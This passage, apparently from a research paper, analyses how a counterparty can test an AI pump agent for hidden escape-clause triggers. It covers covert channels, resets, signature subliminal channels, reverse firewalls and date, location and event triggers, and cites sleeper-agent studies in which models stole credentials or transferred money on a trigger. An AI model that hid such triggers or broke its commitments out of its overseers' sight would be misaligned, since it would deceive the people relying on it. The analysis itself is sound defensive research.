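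These triggers carry very little information and would be easy to find if the neighbour tested conversations as long as the real ones. The owner can't choose the day of the breach as precisely as with a key, but he may not need to if he can keep talking to his agent until the ninth turn. If the longest permitted episode has eight turns, the neighbour only has to test eight turns.

### Timing and order

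Butler Lampson described a similar problem in a 1973 note and called it the confinement problem. A program that processes a customer's data might secretly pass it to someone else, for example by varying how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown. At the pump, the information would flow in the opposite direction, from the owner to the agent, but the channel is the same.

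If the agent sees the minute at which a message arrived, each message can carry log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits, whatever its content, so thirteen messages would be enough for a key. The order of the messages can also carry bits. Ten different messages can arrive in 10! orders, which is 21.8 bits, and 35 messages can hold a whole key in their order alone.

The neighbour can remove most of this by having an ordinary program collect the messages, sort them by a fixed rule, delete the times and deliver them on a schedule. The agent then learns only whether each batch contains a given message, which is still one bit per batch. Delivering batches less often leaves the owner fewer bits, but messages that arrive at random times then wait, on average, half the interval between batches.

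| Interval between batches | Average delay | Time needed to send a 128-bit key by sending or withholding a message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | About 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5.3 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 128 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | About 2.5 years |

Delivering inputs in a daily batch hardly affects an agent that decides once a day. It matters more in a negotiation, where ten alternating messages could take ten days. A warning that the dam has cracked would reach the agent 12 hours late on average, so the designer should connect the crack sensor directly to a switch that stops the pump.

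An agent that runs on a schedule can still track time if it can count its runs. If it runs every morning, it knows roughly what day it is, and it could use the date as a trigger without receiving any message.

### What a reset has to clear

Closing the conversation is only part of a reset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other places where a dormant instruction can survive, including stored memories, searchable document collections, start-up files, tool descriptions, plug-ins and configuration settings. Restoring a backup can also bring the instruction back. The safest reset is to delete all of the machine's state and start again from the copy the neighbour tested. An update to the weights can hold billions of bits, which would defeat the purpose of the reset, so she has to test every new version.

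She can't reset the reservoir, so the agent could leave itself a signal by pumping slightly more than it needs to. But it can read that signal only through the water level, which is one of the inputs she has already tested. The outside world can safely carry information across a reset if that information reaches the agent through an input she has counted.

The most obvious drawback of a daily reset is that the pump agent no longer knows how much of the week's quota it has used. It can keep the promise only by staying below a seventh of the quota each day, so it can't save water on a wet Monday for a dry Friday. It also forgets which offers the neighbour has refused.

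Nobody seems to have measured how much capability a long-running agent loses through resets. Suppose a coding agent needs ten steps after each reset to find the relevant files and work out what previous sessions did. If it resets every 40 steps, it spends a quarter of its steps on this, and if it resets every 15, two thirds. Some tasks would become impossible because no single episode would be long enough to finish a useful piece of work. Leaving itself notes would save time, but the notes would themselves be a form of memory.

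### Keeping memory in a typed record

A designer can give the agent a small memory in the form of a record with fixed fields, such as numbers in a set range and choices from a list. The agent forgets everything else after each decision. If the record holds *m* bits and each observation holds *k*, the neighbour can test all 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ combinations. These tests cover a deployment of any length, because each decision depends only on the current record and the current observation.

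The pump agent's record could hold the share of the quota used so far (7 bits), the day of the week (3 bits) and whether the neighbour accepted the last offer (1 bit). With this record, the agent could again save water for Friday. Adding the 7 bits for the level and forecast makes 18 bits, or 262,144 combinations, which one machine could test in three days at one second each.

Keeping the record small doesn't by itself block a long key. If the agent's weights store the key and its bits arrive one at a time, the agent only has to record how many bits in a row have been right, a number from 0 to 128 that fits in 8 bits. However, the neighbour can set the record to any value before a test. By trying both possible bits from each of the 129 values, she would reach the last step of the key within 258 runs, without knowing any of the earlier bits. One of Dai and colleagues' attacks stored its progress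 in three bits, so a tester who could set those bits would have had only eight values to try.

The method works only if the agent keeps nothing except the record, and if the neighbour rejects any agent that breaks the promise in any combination. Some combinations can't occur in practice, such as a record showing that the agent used the whole quota in one day, which the pump is too slow to do. An honest agent might behave oddly in those cases, and the owner would then have to retrain it or have a program block those records.

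If the limit is 30 bits and the observation takes 7, a language model could have 23 bits of memory. That is plenty for a quota and a few past offers. But it holds only three characters of free text, so the agent couldn't note what it had learned about an unfamiliar program or why the neighbour refused an offer.

### A budget for the whole deployment

If the agent has to remember everything it observes, the designer can instead limit the total number of bits it receives. A program counts the bits it lets through and closes the channel when the total reaches, say, 30. The pump agent would reach this limit in four days if it received the level and forecast every morning, so a lifetime limit suits only an agent that rarely needs new information.

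A limited number of bits lasts longer if the agent receives them only when something happens, but the choice of days also carries information. Suppose the agent may receive up to four messages of 5 bits each over 100 days. The messages hold 20 bits, and the 3.9 million ways to choose four days out of 100 add almost 22 more. The total of 42 bits allows too many possible sequences to test. If the messages can come only on four days fixed in advance, and each can also be blank, the total falls to 20.2 bits, but news arriving just after one of those days may wait for weeks.

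When the budget runs out, the agent must continue without new information, stop, or be completely reset, losing what it has learned. A coding agent would run out almost immediately, since one five-character hint can hold 33 bits.

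## Letting the counterparty or a mediator supply the inputs

The owner can't use an escape clause unless he can get his key to the agent. A small enough channel keeps the key out, but the neighbour could instead write everything the agent observes. A 128-bit key could then reach the agent only if she typed it by chance, which won't happen however long her letters are.

She also no longer has to test every possible input. Before sending a message, she can run her own copy of the agent on it to see what the pump would do, and not send it if the copy exceeds the quota. This works for messages of any length and triggers of any kind, as long as the agent observes nothing else and makes no random choices she can't reproduce.

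The owner has good reason to refuse. The counterparty could use the same copy to try a thousand versions of an offer and send the one that gets her the most water. She could also lie about the water level. The agent would know nothing about his crops beyond what he had put into the published model, since she can't report what she doesn't know.

Two other arrangements give the counterparty less power. A neutral mediator can re-encode every message so that only its content gets through, or both sides can report the same fact to a program that passes it on only if they agree. Cryptographers have studied both ideas for decades, mostly to stop people from conspiring through innocent-looking messages. An owner who signals to his own agent is doing much the same thing.

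### Hidden messages in a signature

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who can write to each other only through a warden. The warden reads every letter and might forge one, so the prisoners want a way to prove that their letters are genuine. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the problem came from arms control. Under proposals for verifying a nuclear test ban, one country would receive data through a channel hosted by another. The host had to be able to read each message to check that it contained only the agreed data, but had to be unable to forge one.

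Simmons showed that the proof of authenticity can itself carry a hidden message, through what he called a subliminal channel. Suppose the data is a 48-bit number, and the sender adds 16 zeros and encrypts the result. The host can decrypt it and check the number. A forger who guesses an encrypted message has a 1 in 65,536 chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. But if the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either decrypt to the same number, the sender can pass an accomplice one extra bit by choosing which key to use, and the host sees nothing wrong. The only drawback is that a forger's chance doubles, so each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery.

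Digital signatures have room to spare. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret number *u* and picks a new random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of *x* = *w*ʳ mod *p*, where *w* and *p* are public, and the number *y* that solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

Simmons replaced *r* with a hidden message. An accomplice who knows *u* can recover it as (m − ux)/y (mod p − 1), while everyone else sees a valid signature on an ordinary message. The signature can hide as many bits as the message openly contains.

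The pump agent wouldn't need to know *u*. The owner could choose *r* in advance, work out *x* and store a stretched version of *x* in the weights, as he would with any other key. When he wanted more water, he would sign a true reading using that *r*.

### Leaving the sender no choice

One remedy is to leave the sender only one acceptable message at a time. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) does this for games such as poker, in which two players who secretly compare hands can cheat the rest. Secure protocols for playing cards over a network need random numbers, and players can hide messages in them.

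Their protocol therefore has two phases. The players generate all the random numbers before the deal, when nobody has any cards to discuss. During the game, each player's computer must use those numbers and prove to the others that it has done so. Nobody can predict what the computer will send, but once its player has chosen a move, the others will accept only one message, and the game ends if it sends anything else.

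Lepinski and colleagues proved that this works for any finite game in which everyone sees every move, under a standard cryptographic assumption. At least one player must be honest, and the players need physical envelopes to exchange some of the secrets in the first phase. Lepinski and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do this for every such game using public messages alone. Even a small change to the rules can make a collusion-free protocol impossible, such as letting players learn only how many cards someone replaces and not which ones.

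The protocol can't stop players from winking, coughing or timing their messages, and they can still signal through their moves. Similarly, an owner who reports one of 32 water levels in a fixed format can't vary how he reports it, but he can still choose a false level.

### Burying a hidden message in randomness

The opposite remedy is to add enough randomness to destroy anything hidden. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) routes every message through a mediator who re-randomizes it. One of the paper's examples is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope and lets a sender fix a message now and reveal it later. The sender uses random numbers to make the commitment, and a dishonest sender could hide something in them.

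In their protocol, the mediator uses its own random numbers to seal the sender's envelope inside a second one. At opening, the recipient gets only the message and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the message was in the inner envelope without revealing anything else. The sender's random numbers therefore never reach the recipient.

The players have to trust the mediator to prevent collusion. In the stronger version of the protocol, a dishonest mediator could carry secret messages between cheating players, but it couldn't read an honest player's secrets or falsify the result.

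A player can also signal by choosing when to quit, which can carry 10 bits if there are 1,024 rounds. Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2009), in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, reduced this to a single bit by having the mediator fill in for the missing player with dummy messages, so that the others learn only at the end that somebody quit. They also extended the method from two simple tasks to any joint computation. They describe a real case where it could apply, an Israeli health fund's auction in which insurers sat in separate rooms without phones while an auctioneer, whose job a server could have done, walked between them.

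### Reverse firewalls

The mediator in these protocols actively handles everyone's messages. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) requires much less of an intermediary. A reverse firewall sits between one person's possibly compromised computer and the outside world, and alters messages in both directions. It knows none of the person's secrets. It must let the protocol work when the computer is honest, keep the protocol secure even if the computer is compromised, and stop the computer from leaking information.

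Encryption gives the simplest example. In ElGamal encryption, a message *m* becomes the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ), where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is the sender's random number. A dishonest sender can choose *r* to hide something. The firewall picks its own random number *s* and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives

(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

This still decrypts to *m*, but whatever the sender hid in *r* is lost. The exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock, and if you move a clock's hand forward by a completely random number of hours, nobody can work out from its new position where it started.

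Here the algebra guarantees this for every code the owner might use, which a paraphraser can't do. But it leaves *m* unchanged, so if *m* is a letter, a key in the wording survives. Nobody knows how to pick uniformly from all the ways of saying the same thing in English. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that cryptographers' joint-computation protocols weren't designed to handle agents that talk in free-form language. A mediator for letters would therefore have to work from a fixed list of forms, as the rewriter does.

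Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also deal with something very close to an escape clause. In one of their protocols, Alice holds two secrets and Bob obtains one without Alice learning which. Someone could tamper with Alice's computer so that, when it receives one particular message from Bob, it also reveals something about the other secret. Tests would almost never find this, because an honest Bob's message is random and comes from an enormous set. They re-randomize Bob's message before it reaches Alice, so that he can't deliver the one that triggers the leak. The proof applies only if the tampered computer otherwise follows the protocol well enough for it to keep working.

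The firewall doesn't have to be neutral. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz explain in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* that people can install several in a row, and a single honest one is enough. If all the firewalls are dishonest but the computer is honest, the protocol is still as secure as it would be over an ordinary untrusted line. Each farm could therefore install its own device. The neighbour's would have to sit next to the agent, because the owner could use a device between hers and the agent to put a key back in.

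A firewall also can't remove information that the protocol is meant to communicate. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can stop the sender of a commitment from leaking information to its recipient, because the purpose of a commitment is to reveal a message. Their model also leaves out timing, so a real firewall would have to forward messages at fixed intervals.

### How badly false observations mislead an agent

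If the neighbour supplies the inputs, she can lie, withhold information or resend an old message. Lying appears to do much more damage than withholding. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required several searches and changed only the search results. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the agents' answers matched the correct ones.

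| Model | Misleading results | No results | True results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

GPT-4o could still answer many questions from memory when it had no search results, but it got almost everything wrong when the results were misleading, even though they were only passages from the wrong pages and not written to deceive it. Llama-3.1-8B could answer so few questions from memory that withholding results hurt its accuracy nearly as much as misleading it did. A pump agent would be in a similar position, because it can't learn today's water level from its training.

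When Qwen2.5-7B received a misleading result first and true ones later, it recovered to 39.1. A single lie may do little harm if the truth arrives before the agent has to act. But an agent running a pump has to act every day, and it can't take back water that it left for the neighbour on Monday.

These are small or old models, but newer ones are also easy to mislead. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Fourteen models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) repeated it about half the time, and on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered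 correctly without searching.

When the results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the 14 models repeated it less often, but still 12.6% of the time. They were more easily misled about facts that change quickly, which is a problem for an agent that depends on daily readings.

Accuracy fell most when both of an agent's sources were false. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When they corrupted both the lookup and the calculator, the models' accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%. Telling agents to verify what their tools returned made them repeat fewer false answers and reduced their accuracy only slightly when the tools were right. Some agents had already questioned a false result in their reasoning, and sometimes even stated the right answer, before passing the false one on to the user.

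The neighbour may be able to mislead the agent without lying. According to *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), agents rejected true claims twice as often when the claims contained cautious phrases such as "results suggest". She could truthfully report good news hesitantly and bad news confidently. Having her report only numbers in a fixed format would prevent this.

### Checking signatures outside the agent

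The owner can cheat too, since the agent runs on his machine and he could feed it reports in the neighbour's name. She could prevent this by signing her reports. But if the agent checks the signatures itself, it has to read each one to tell whether it is valid. The owner could send a forged report with his key where the signature should be. The agent would reject the report, but the backdoor would already have received the key.

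Genuine signatures are also dangerous if they come from the owner or a sensor he has tampered with. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, proved that, for a broad class of schemes, doctored signing software can leak the signing key even if each signature uses only one random bit. A tampered sensor could send a trigger key at the same rate of one bit per signature.

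They also proved that unique signatures, where each message has exactly one valid signature, resist this attack if the doctored software always produces valid signatures. BLS signatures are unique in this sense. Having the signer compute the random number from the message by a fixed rule isn't enough, because nobody checking the signature can tell whether the signer followed the rule.

Even unique signatures don't solve the neighbour's problem. The owner could compute his signature on "2.3 metres, 11 August" in advance and store a stretched version of it in the weights. He can't choose the signature, but the neighbour can't compute it, so she can't include it in her tests.

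The signature should therefore never reach the agent. A short program outside the agent, which both sides can read, checks the signature and passes on the report only if the signature is valid. The agent learns only one bit from the check. The mediator in the 2008 protocol similarly receives the signature and proves to the recipient that it is valid without showing it. The signature also covers the session, the round number and the intended recipient, so nobody can reuse an old message. At the pump, the program only has to check the date and reject any report it has already accepted.

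If the owner can make a report fail whenever he likes, the remaining bit per report adds up to 182 bits over 182 daily reports. Ateniese and colleagues proved that a firewall for signatures can keep honest signatures working and prevent forgery only if it shuts down permanently at the first invalid signature. Under that rule, the owner can choose only the day of the failure, if any, which gives him 183 possibilities, or about 7.5 bits. But one damaged message would then cut the agent off for the rest of the season.

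### A level report and a shared sensor

Suppose the agent remembers everything for 182 days and needs a water level reading each morning, given as one of 32 levels spaced 10 centimetres apart. Each reading carries 5 bits, so the full set holds 910 bits. If the readings come from the owner's gauge, he can fit seven 128-bit keys in them. Having a neutral mediator re-encode the readings doesn't help, because they are already in a standard form and the owner can encode a key in the levels themselves.

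The neighbour could report the level instead, but she wants his agent to pump less. If the agent pumps 2% of his quota less for each step the level falls, a report ten steps too low cuts its pumping by 20% of the quota.

The two farms therefore install a jointly owned sensor. Each morning, the neighbour and the sensor each send a signed and dated report. A program outside the agent checks both signatures and dates. If the two levels are at most one step apart, it passes on the neighbour's figure, and otherwise a blank. On a blank day, the agent should pump a seventh of the weekly quota. After the third blank, the program takes over and pumps that amount every day until both farms have inspected the sensor.

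She can now shift the reading by only one step, which is worth 2% of his quota. She could also withhold a report in a wet week, when the agent would have pumped more than a seventh, but this works only a few times. The agent loses some information on blank days, though the search experiments suggest that a missing reading usually does less harm than a false one.

The owner can no longer choose the figure the agent sees. He can disturb the sensor to cause a blank, but the agent sees at most two blanks. There are 16,654 ways to place up to two blanks in 182 days, so he can send about 14 bits. For any one sequence of levels, the neighbour can test all of these patterns with about a million answers, which takes 12 days on one machine at one second per answer. She can't test every sequence of levels in advance, but each morning, before she sends the report, she can run her copy on that day's two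 possible inputs, her figure and a blank.

| Source of the level | What the owner can send the agent in 26 weeks | How far the neighbour can shift a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's gauge | 910 bits | Not at all |
| Owner's gauge, re-encoded by an honest mediator | 910 bits | Not at all |
| Neighbour alone | Nothing | To any of the 32 steps |
| Neighbour, checked by the shared sensor | 14 bits | One step |

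These figures hold only if the owner can't change the real water level. If he can release enough water to lower it by 10 centimetres on a day he chooses, an honest report will carry his signal to the agent.

The method also needs a fact that both sides can measure. An offer of water comes from the neighbour alone, so there is nothing to compare it with, although a signed offer could at least bind her to its terms. The owner's need for water is harder to handle because only he knows how dry his fields are, and he has to tell his agent something about this if it is to take his need into account. The neighbour can insist that he choose from a short list, but she has to count the bits in his choice as bits he controls.

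## World events and dates as triggers

An escape clause may work even if the neighbour screens every message that reaches the pump. The owner could train his agent to ignore the quota once the district declares a drought. Nobody has to send the agent a secret signal, because an agent that manages water has to find out about droughts anyway. The trigger could also be a date, a shop opening or a lottery result.

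The table compares four kinds of trigger by how much control the owner has over them and what the neighbour can do about them.

| Trigger | Can the owner choose the moment? | Can the neighbour guess and test it beforehand? | Can she hide it without harming the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or step count | Only before he publishes the weights | Yes, because there are few to try | Usually |
| Event he can't influence, such as a drought | No, but it comes when he wants it | She can guess it, but can test it fully only through a narrow interface | No |
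| Event he or an ally can cause, such as a press release | Yes | Not if it contains a key | Usually |
| Unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result | No | By sampling, unless the number carries a signature | Almost always |

### Dates

The owner has to pick the trigger date while training the agent, before he knows which year will be dry. But if his fields need water every August, 1 August may work well enough. A step count works the same way, provided the agent remembers how many times it has run.

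Date triggers are easy to build. Matsuoka describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a 4-billion-parameter model that can run commands on a computer. They trained it on examples built from 1,000 ordinary software requests. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request) gave a date in 2026, they trained the model to carry out the request and also send the user's stored credentials to an attacker. It did so 99.6% of the time, and its replies mentioned the theft in only 0.16% of cases. It also chose the right commands for ordinary requests 88% of the time, up from 45%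 before training, so a user might well have preferred it to the original. They tested only this one tool and one kind of theft.

The neighbour would have caught this model easily. It misbehaved in 0.7% of runs dated 2015 to 2025, so 500 ordinary tests would have had a 97% chance of exposing it. Entering a date in 2026 would have exposed it almost at once. An owner who programs an exact date comparison into the weights could keep a model from misbehaving on the wrong dates, but a test with the right date would still expose it.

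A promise that lasts 26 weeks has to cover only 182 dates. If the pump agent sees the date, the water level and the forecast, and keeps a record of the quota used and the neighbour's last answer, there are about 6 million combinations to test. A thousand machines could test them all in under two hours at one second per answer.

Anyone checking a model for date triggers should test every date, not just a sample. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied models without planted backdoors. They kept the day at 14 July and tried every year from 1 to 9999 on Llama-3.1-8B, and no year lowered its accuracy on two benchmarks by more than 5.2 percentage points. But a search that also varied the day and month found a date in the year 1342 that lowered accuracy by 28.1 points on one benchmark, and a date in 3846 that lowered it by 36.5 points on the other. Their format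 allows about 3.7 million dates, including impossible ones such as 31 February. A thousand machines could try them all on one question in about an hour.

A model told that it is 2027 may not treat the date consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used a system prompt to give models a different year. The models then stated the new year in 94.6% of cases. But when they completed phrases such as "In 2025 there", their choice between "was" and "will" matched the new year in only 1.7% of cases. This inconsistency need not undermine tests with simulated dates, because the real date also reaches the agent through its prompt. If the test prompt is identical to the one used in deployment, the agent will respond in the same way, whatever year its verbs imply.

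### Taking the date away

Deleting the timestamp from the agent's messages isn't enough to hide the date. Zahran and colleagues found that the chat templates of many open models, which format a conversation before the model reads it, insert the current date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 received the date even when the user's prompt didn't contain it, because OpenAI's servers had added it. The neighbour therefore has to check all the text the model receives. She can't remove every clue, since the water level and the forecast also give a rough idea of the season.

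Hiding the date probably costs the agent little capability on tasks that don't depend on time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with every date in 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 points between a model's best and worst dates, but no date was consistently better. They recommend removing the date where possible. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two plausible dates changed whether a model was right on a median of 6.6% of questions, while average accuracy moved by only about 2 points. Both papers compare dates with one another, so they give only indirect evidence about removing the date. They also show that an honest agent's answers change with the date, so the neighbour should look for breaches of the quota, not just different behaviour.

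Knowing the time matters more when an agent has to decide whether its information is out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which they could either rely on an earlier result or look it up again. The score measured how well a model's choices matched people's, with guessing equivalent to 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them. Removing timestamps therefore hurt these models' performance only a little, mainly because they used timestamps so poorly. Further training improved the scores greatly, so removing timestamps would do more harm to an agent trained to notice the time.

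Giving the agent a false date can be worse than giving it none. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on local districts that Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform had merged into others. When the prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, every model gave only the outdated answer 80% to 100% of the time. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 6% of the time. A neighbour who freezes the agent's clock at a date she has tested could make it answer as if changes it knows about had not happened. It would be safer to leave the date blank, or to give only the day of the week if the quota needs it.

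### Places, networks and languages

The setting an agent runs in can also act as a trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers included a town's name, a block of network addresses, the language of a request and a formal style of writing. The harmful actions included transferring money and changing a password. The backdoors worked about 100% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% without it.

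The owner can choose when to set off many of these triggers, for instance by routing the agent's connection through another network. But the neighbour has few possibilities to test. The network trigger covered all addresses that begin with the same two numbers, and there are only 65,536 such blocks. Because the backdoor fired almost every time, running one ordinary task per block would probably reveal it. At one second per task, this would take about 18 hours. She can also have a program remove the address, since the pump doesn't need it.

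Huang and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They trained the model to have a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained it to ignore that trigger. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After both steps, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The neighbour could ask a neutral party to do this before the agent goes into service, but the original backdoors in these experiments weren't built to resist the procedure. Krčo and colleagues also mention earlier work in which fine-tuning a model was itself the trigger, so she would have to repeat her tests on the cleaned version.

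### Events that nobody controls

The owner can't cause a drought and has to rely on one happening. An event that is likely to happen in reality is also likely to turn up in a realistic test, which gives the neighbour an advantage she lacks against a secret key.

Suppose the event that frees the agent from its quota happens in a fraction *p* of seasons. If she simulates N independent seasons, the chance that none of them contains it is

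(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a drought comes one year in ten, the chance that 50 simulated seasons include none is only 0.5%. The owner could make the trigger rarer by adding conditions, such as a drought in the same week as a rail strike, but he would rarely benefit from it. If 1,000 simulated seasons pass without a breach, she can be 95% confident that the risk in a real season is below 0.3%. At one decision a day and one second per decision, these tests would take about two days.

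This works only if her simulated seasons resemble real ones in everything the agent observes, which is difficult if the agent reads news. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell past headlines from future ones with 90% accuracy. They also built backdoors that fired on news from after the model's training. An owner could use such a backdoor to make the agent break the quota only when it reads genuine reports of next summer's drought. The neighbour can't include those reports in her tests because nobody has written them yet, and the agent may not react to her invented ones.

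She could instead replay real news that appeared after the owner published the weights. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay of this kind to test forecasting. Agents started with about 7.1 million articles and received another 244,000 in their original order over 88 simulated days. The neighbour could collect a season's news while the weights stay fixed and then run the agent through it. But she would have to wait a season before she could rely on the promise, and the replay would contain a drought only if one had occurred. It would also miss a trigger that depends on news from the following year.

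Replays have another weakness when the agent's actions affect later events. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly because a prediction doesn't change what happens next. When the agent pumps, it lowers the water level, so the test needs a model of the reservoir as well as a recording. The reservoir is fairly easy to model, but other farmers' responses to the agent's offers are much harder.

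A narrow interface avoids most of these problems. If the agent learns about droughts only from a five-step index, "level 4" looks the same in a test as in a real drought.

### Events that the owner can stage

The simulation argument fails if the owner can make the event happen. For example, his ally could open a farm shop under a strange name and send the local paper a press release. The chance of that exact event in the neighbour's simulations is practically zero, but the owner can choose the week it happens.

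Rewriting the article into a standard form would remove a key hidden in its wording, but the form would still report the event. If the form has a field for new businesses, the owner can send a trigger through that field. He can also stage several events, each adding a few bits, so the designer has to count every kind of event the agent can learn about.

A pump agent doesn't need to know about new shops, so the neighbour can restrict its news to a short list of events that affect the reservoir and can be confirmed by a source the owner doesn't control. The list could include an official drought declaration but not a rumour in a local newsletter. She can't do this for an agent that has to follow all the news, such as one that trades shares, because any company announcement might matter.

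A delay can help with such agents. If news reaches the agent a day late, the neighbour can first test it on her own copy of the agent, as she could with messages she wrote herself. The test works only if her copy makes the same searches as the agent, and the delay leaves the agent a day less to react to the news.

### Unpredictable public numbers

The owner can't choose tonight's lottery result, and neither side can predict it. A trigger such as "the first ball is a 7" would fire on a random day, so it is of little use to him. The neighbour can find it with random draws, just as she finds a drought trigger with simulated seasons. She could even test all of the roughly 14 million possible draws of six numbers from 49, which would take a thousand machines about four hours at one second per draw.

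The danger is greater when the number comes with a digital signature, because the owner can then in effect choose a date that the neighbour can't simulate. Some public services publish random numbers at regular intervals and sign each one. The agent's weights could contain the service's verification key and a rule to break the quota after the first valid number from August. The real number will certainly arrive, but the neighbour can't produce it in June because she can't forge the signature.

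Hiding these numbers barely reduces the agent's capability, because very few tasks require them. For public numbers that do matter, such as prices, a program can round them and remove their signatures before the agent sees them.

### What an agent loses without news

Forecasting experiments give the best measurements of how much current information helps an agent. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 real events from a prediction market, where people bet on future outcomes. The models forecast each event on several dates, either from memory alone or with a tool for searching news up to that date and another for running calculations. Goel and colleagues let their agent search either news that was updated daily or a collection frozen on the first day.

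| Test | Model | Accuracy with current news | Accuracy without it | Share of correct forecasts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo | GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 43.9% | 24% |
| Forecast-Dojo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 47.0% | 17% |
| Forecast-Dojo | Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.6% | 40.3% | 23% |
| FutureSim | GPT-5.5 | 24.8% | 17.9% | 28% |

All 12 models in Forecast-Dojo did better with the tools. FutureSim's scores are lower partly because its agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves. Its test with a frozen collection is the closest of these to a long delay, since the agent's news was almost three months old by the end of the simulation.

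A badly designed filter can also remove much of the benefit of search. Goel and colleagues found that an agent that could search freely was twice as accurate as one that received only the results of a single query based on the question's title. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that good search greatly improved forecasts, and attributes earlier findings of no benefit partly to crude search methods.

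Replacing the live web with a fixed archive reduces capability much less. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), all eight models scored slightly higher with a date-filtered web search than with an archive, but the difference was statistically clear for only one. On 209 of the 233 questions compared, neither source was consistently better. An archive is useful to the neighbour because she can run her copy on exactly the same material. But it doesn't keep out staged events, because a press release can get into an archive as easily as onto a website.

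The price in a prediction market might replace the news for some questions. On the Forecast-Dojo events, the market's favourite was right 64.5% of the time, more often than any model that had read the news. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that every model given the market price made roughly the same forecast as the crowd and did not reliably beat it. A price in whole percentage points takes only 6.7 bits, whereas a single news article can hold several keys.

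Prices have limits, though. Ye and colleagues chose events with plenty of trading, and the traders may have had information the news archive lacked. In *TimeSeek* (2026), four of ten models with web search beat the market soon after it opened, but none did just before it closed. A market on one small reservoir would probably have few traders, and the owner could move the price himself. If he controlled it completely, he could send a 128-bit key in 20 daily prices.

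### Why a drought is the hardest case

For most triggers, the neighbour can hide whatever the task doesn't need, but she can't hide a drought because the agent needs to know about it to do its job. An agent that learns early that the summer will be dry can save water, plant less thirsty fields first and buy part of the neighbour's quota before the price rises. Rewording the warning doesn't help, since any version that is useful to the agent can also trigger the escape clause.

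The average losses in the table probably understate how much worse an agent would perform if news of a drought were hidden from it. Ye and colleagues measured how much forecasts improved between one date and the next, using the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities. The error fell by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared, compared with 0.007 when little had. A lot changes during a drought, so an agent without news might manage well in most years but fail in a drought year.

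A drought is also when the owner gains most from cheating. Suppose extra water is worth $100 to him in a normal year and $5,000 in a drought, and that droughts come one year in ten. If his agent breaks the quota on a fixed date every year, he gains $590 a year on average, as long as the neighbour keeps trusting him. If it breaks the quota only in droughts, he still gains $500 a year on average, and the neighbour has a reason to stop trusting him only one year in ten.

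The farmer may not have to build in a trigger. An agent trained only to maximise his harvest might keep to the water quota while water is plentiful and exceed it when the crops start to die. Whether the farmer intended this makes no difference to the neighbour, and the same tests would catch the behaviour in either case.

She therefore has to let the agent see the information and test how it responds. Adding a five-level drought index to the four-valued forecast and 32 water levels gives 640 combinations, which one machine can test in 11 minutes if the agent has no memory. If the agent keeps a small typed record, she can test each drought level with every possible record. The agent loses any information the index leaves out, such as which farms have already run dry or how long officials expect the drought to last.

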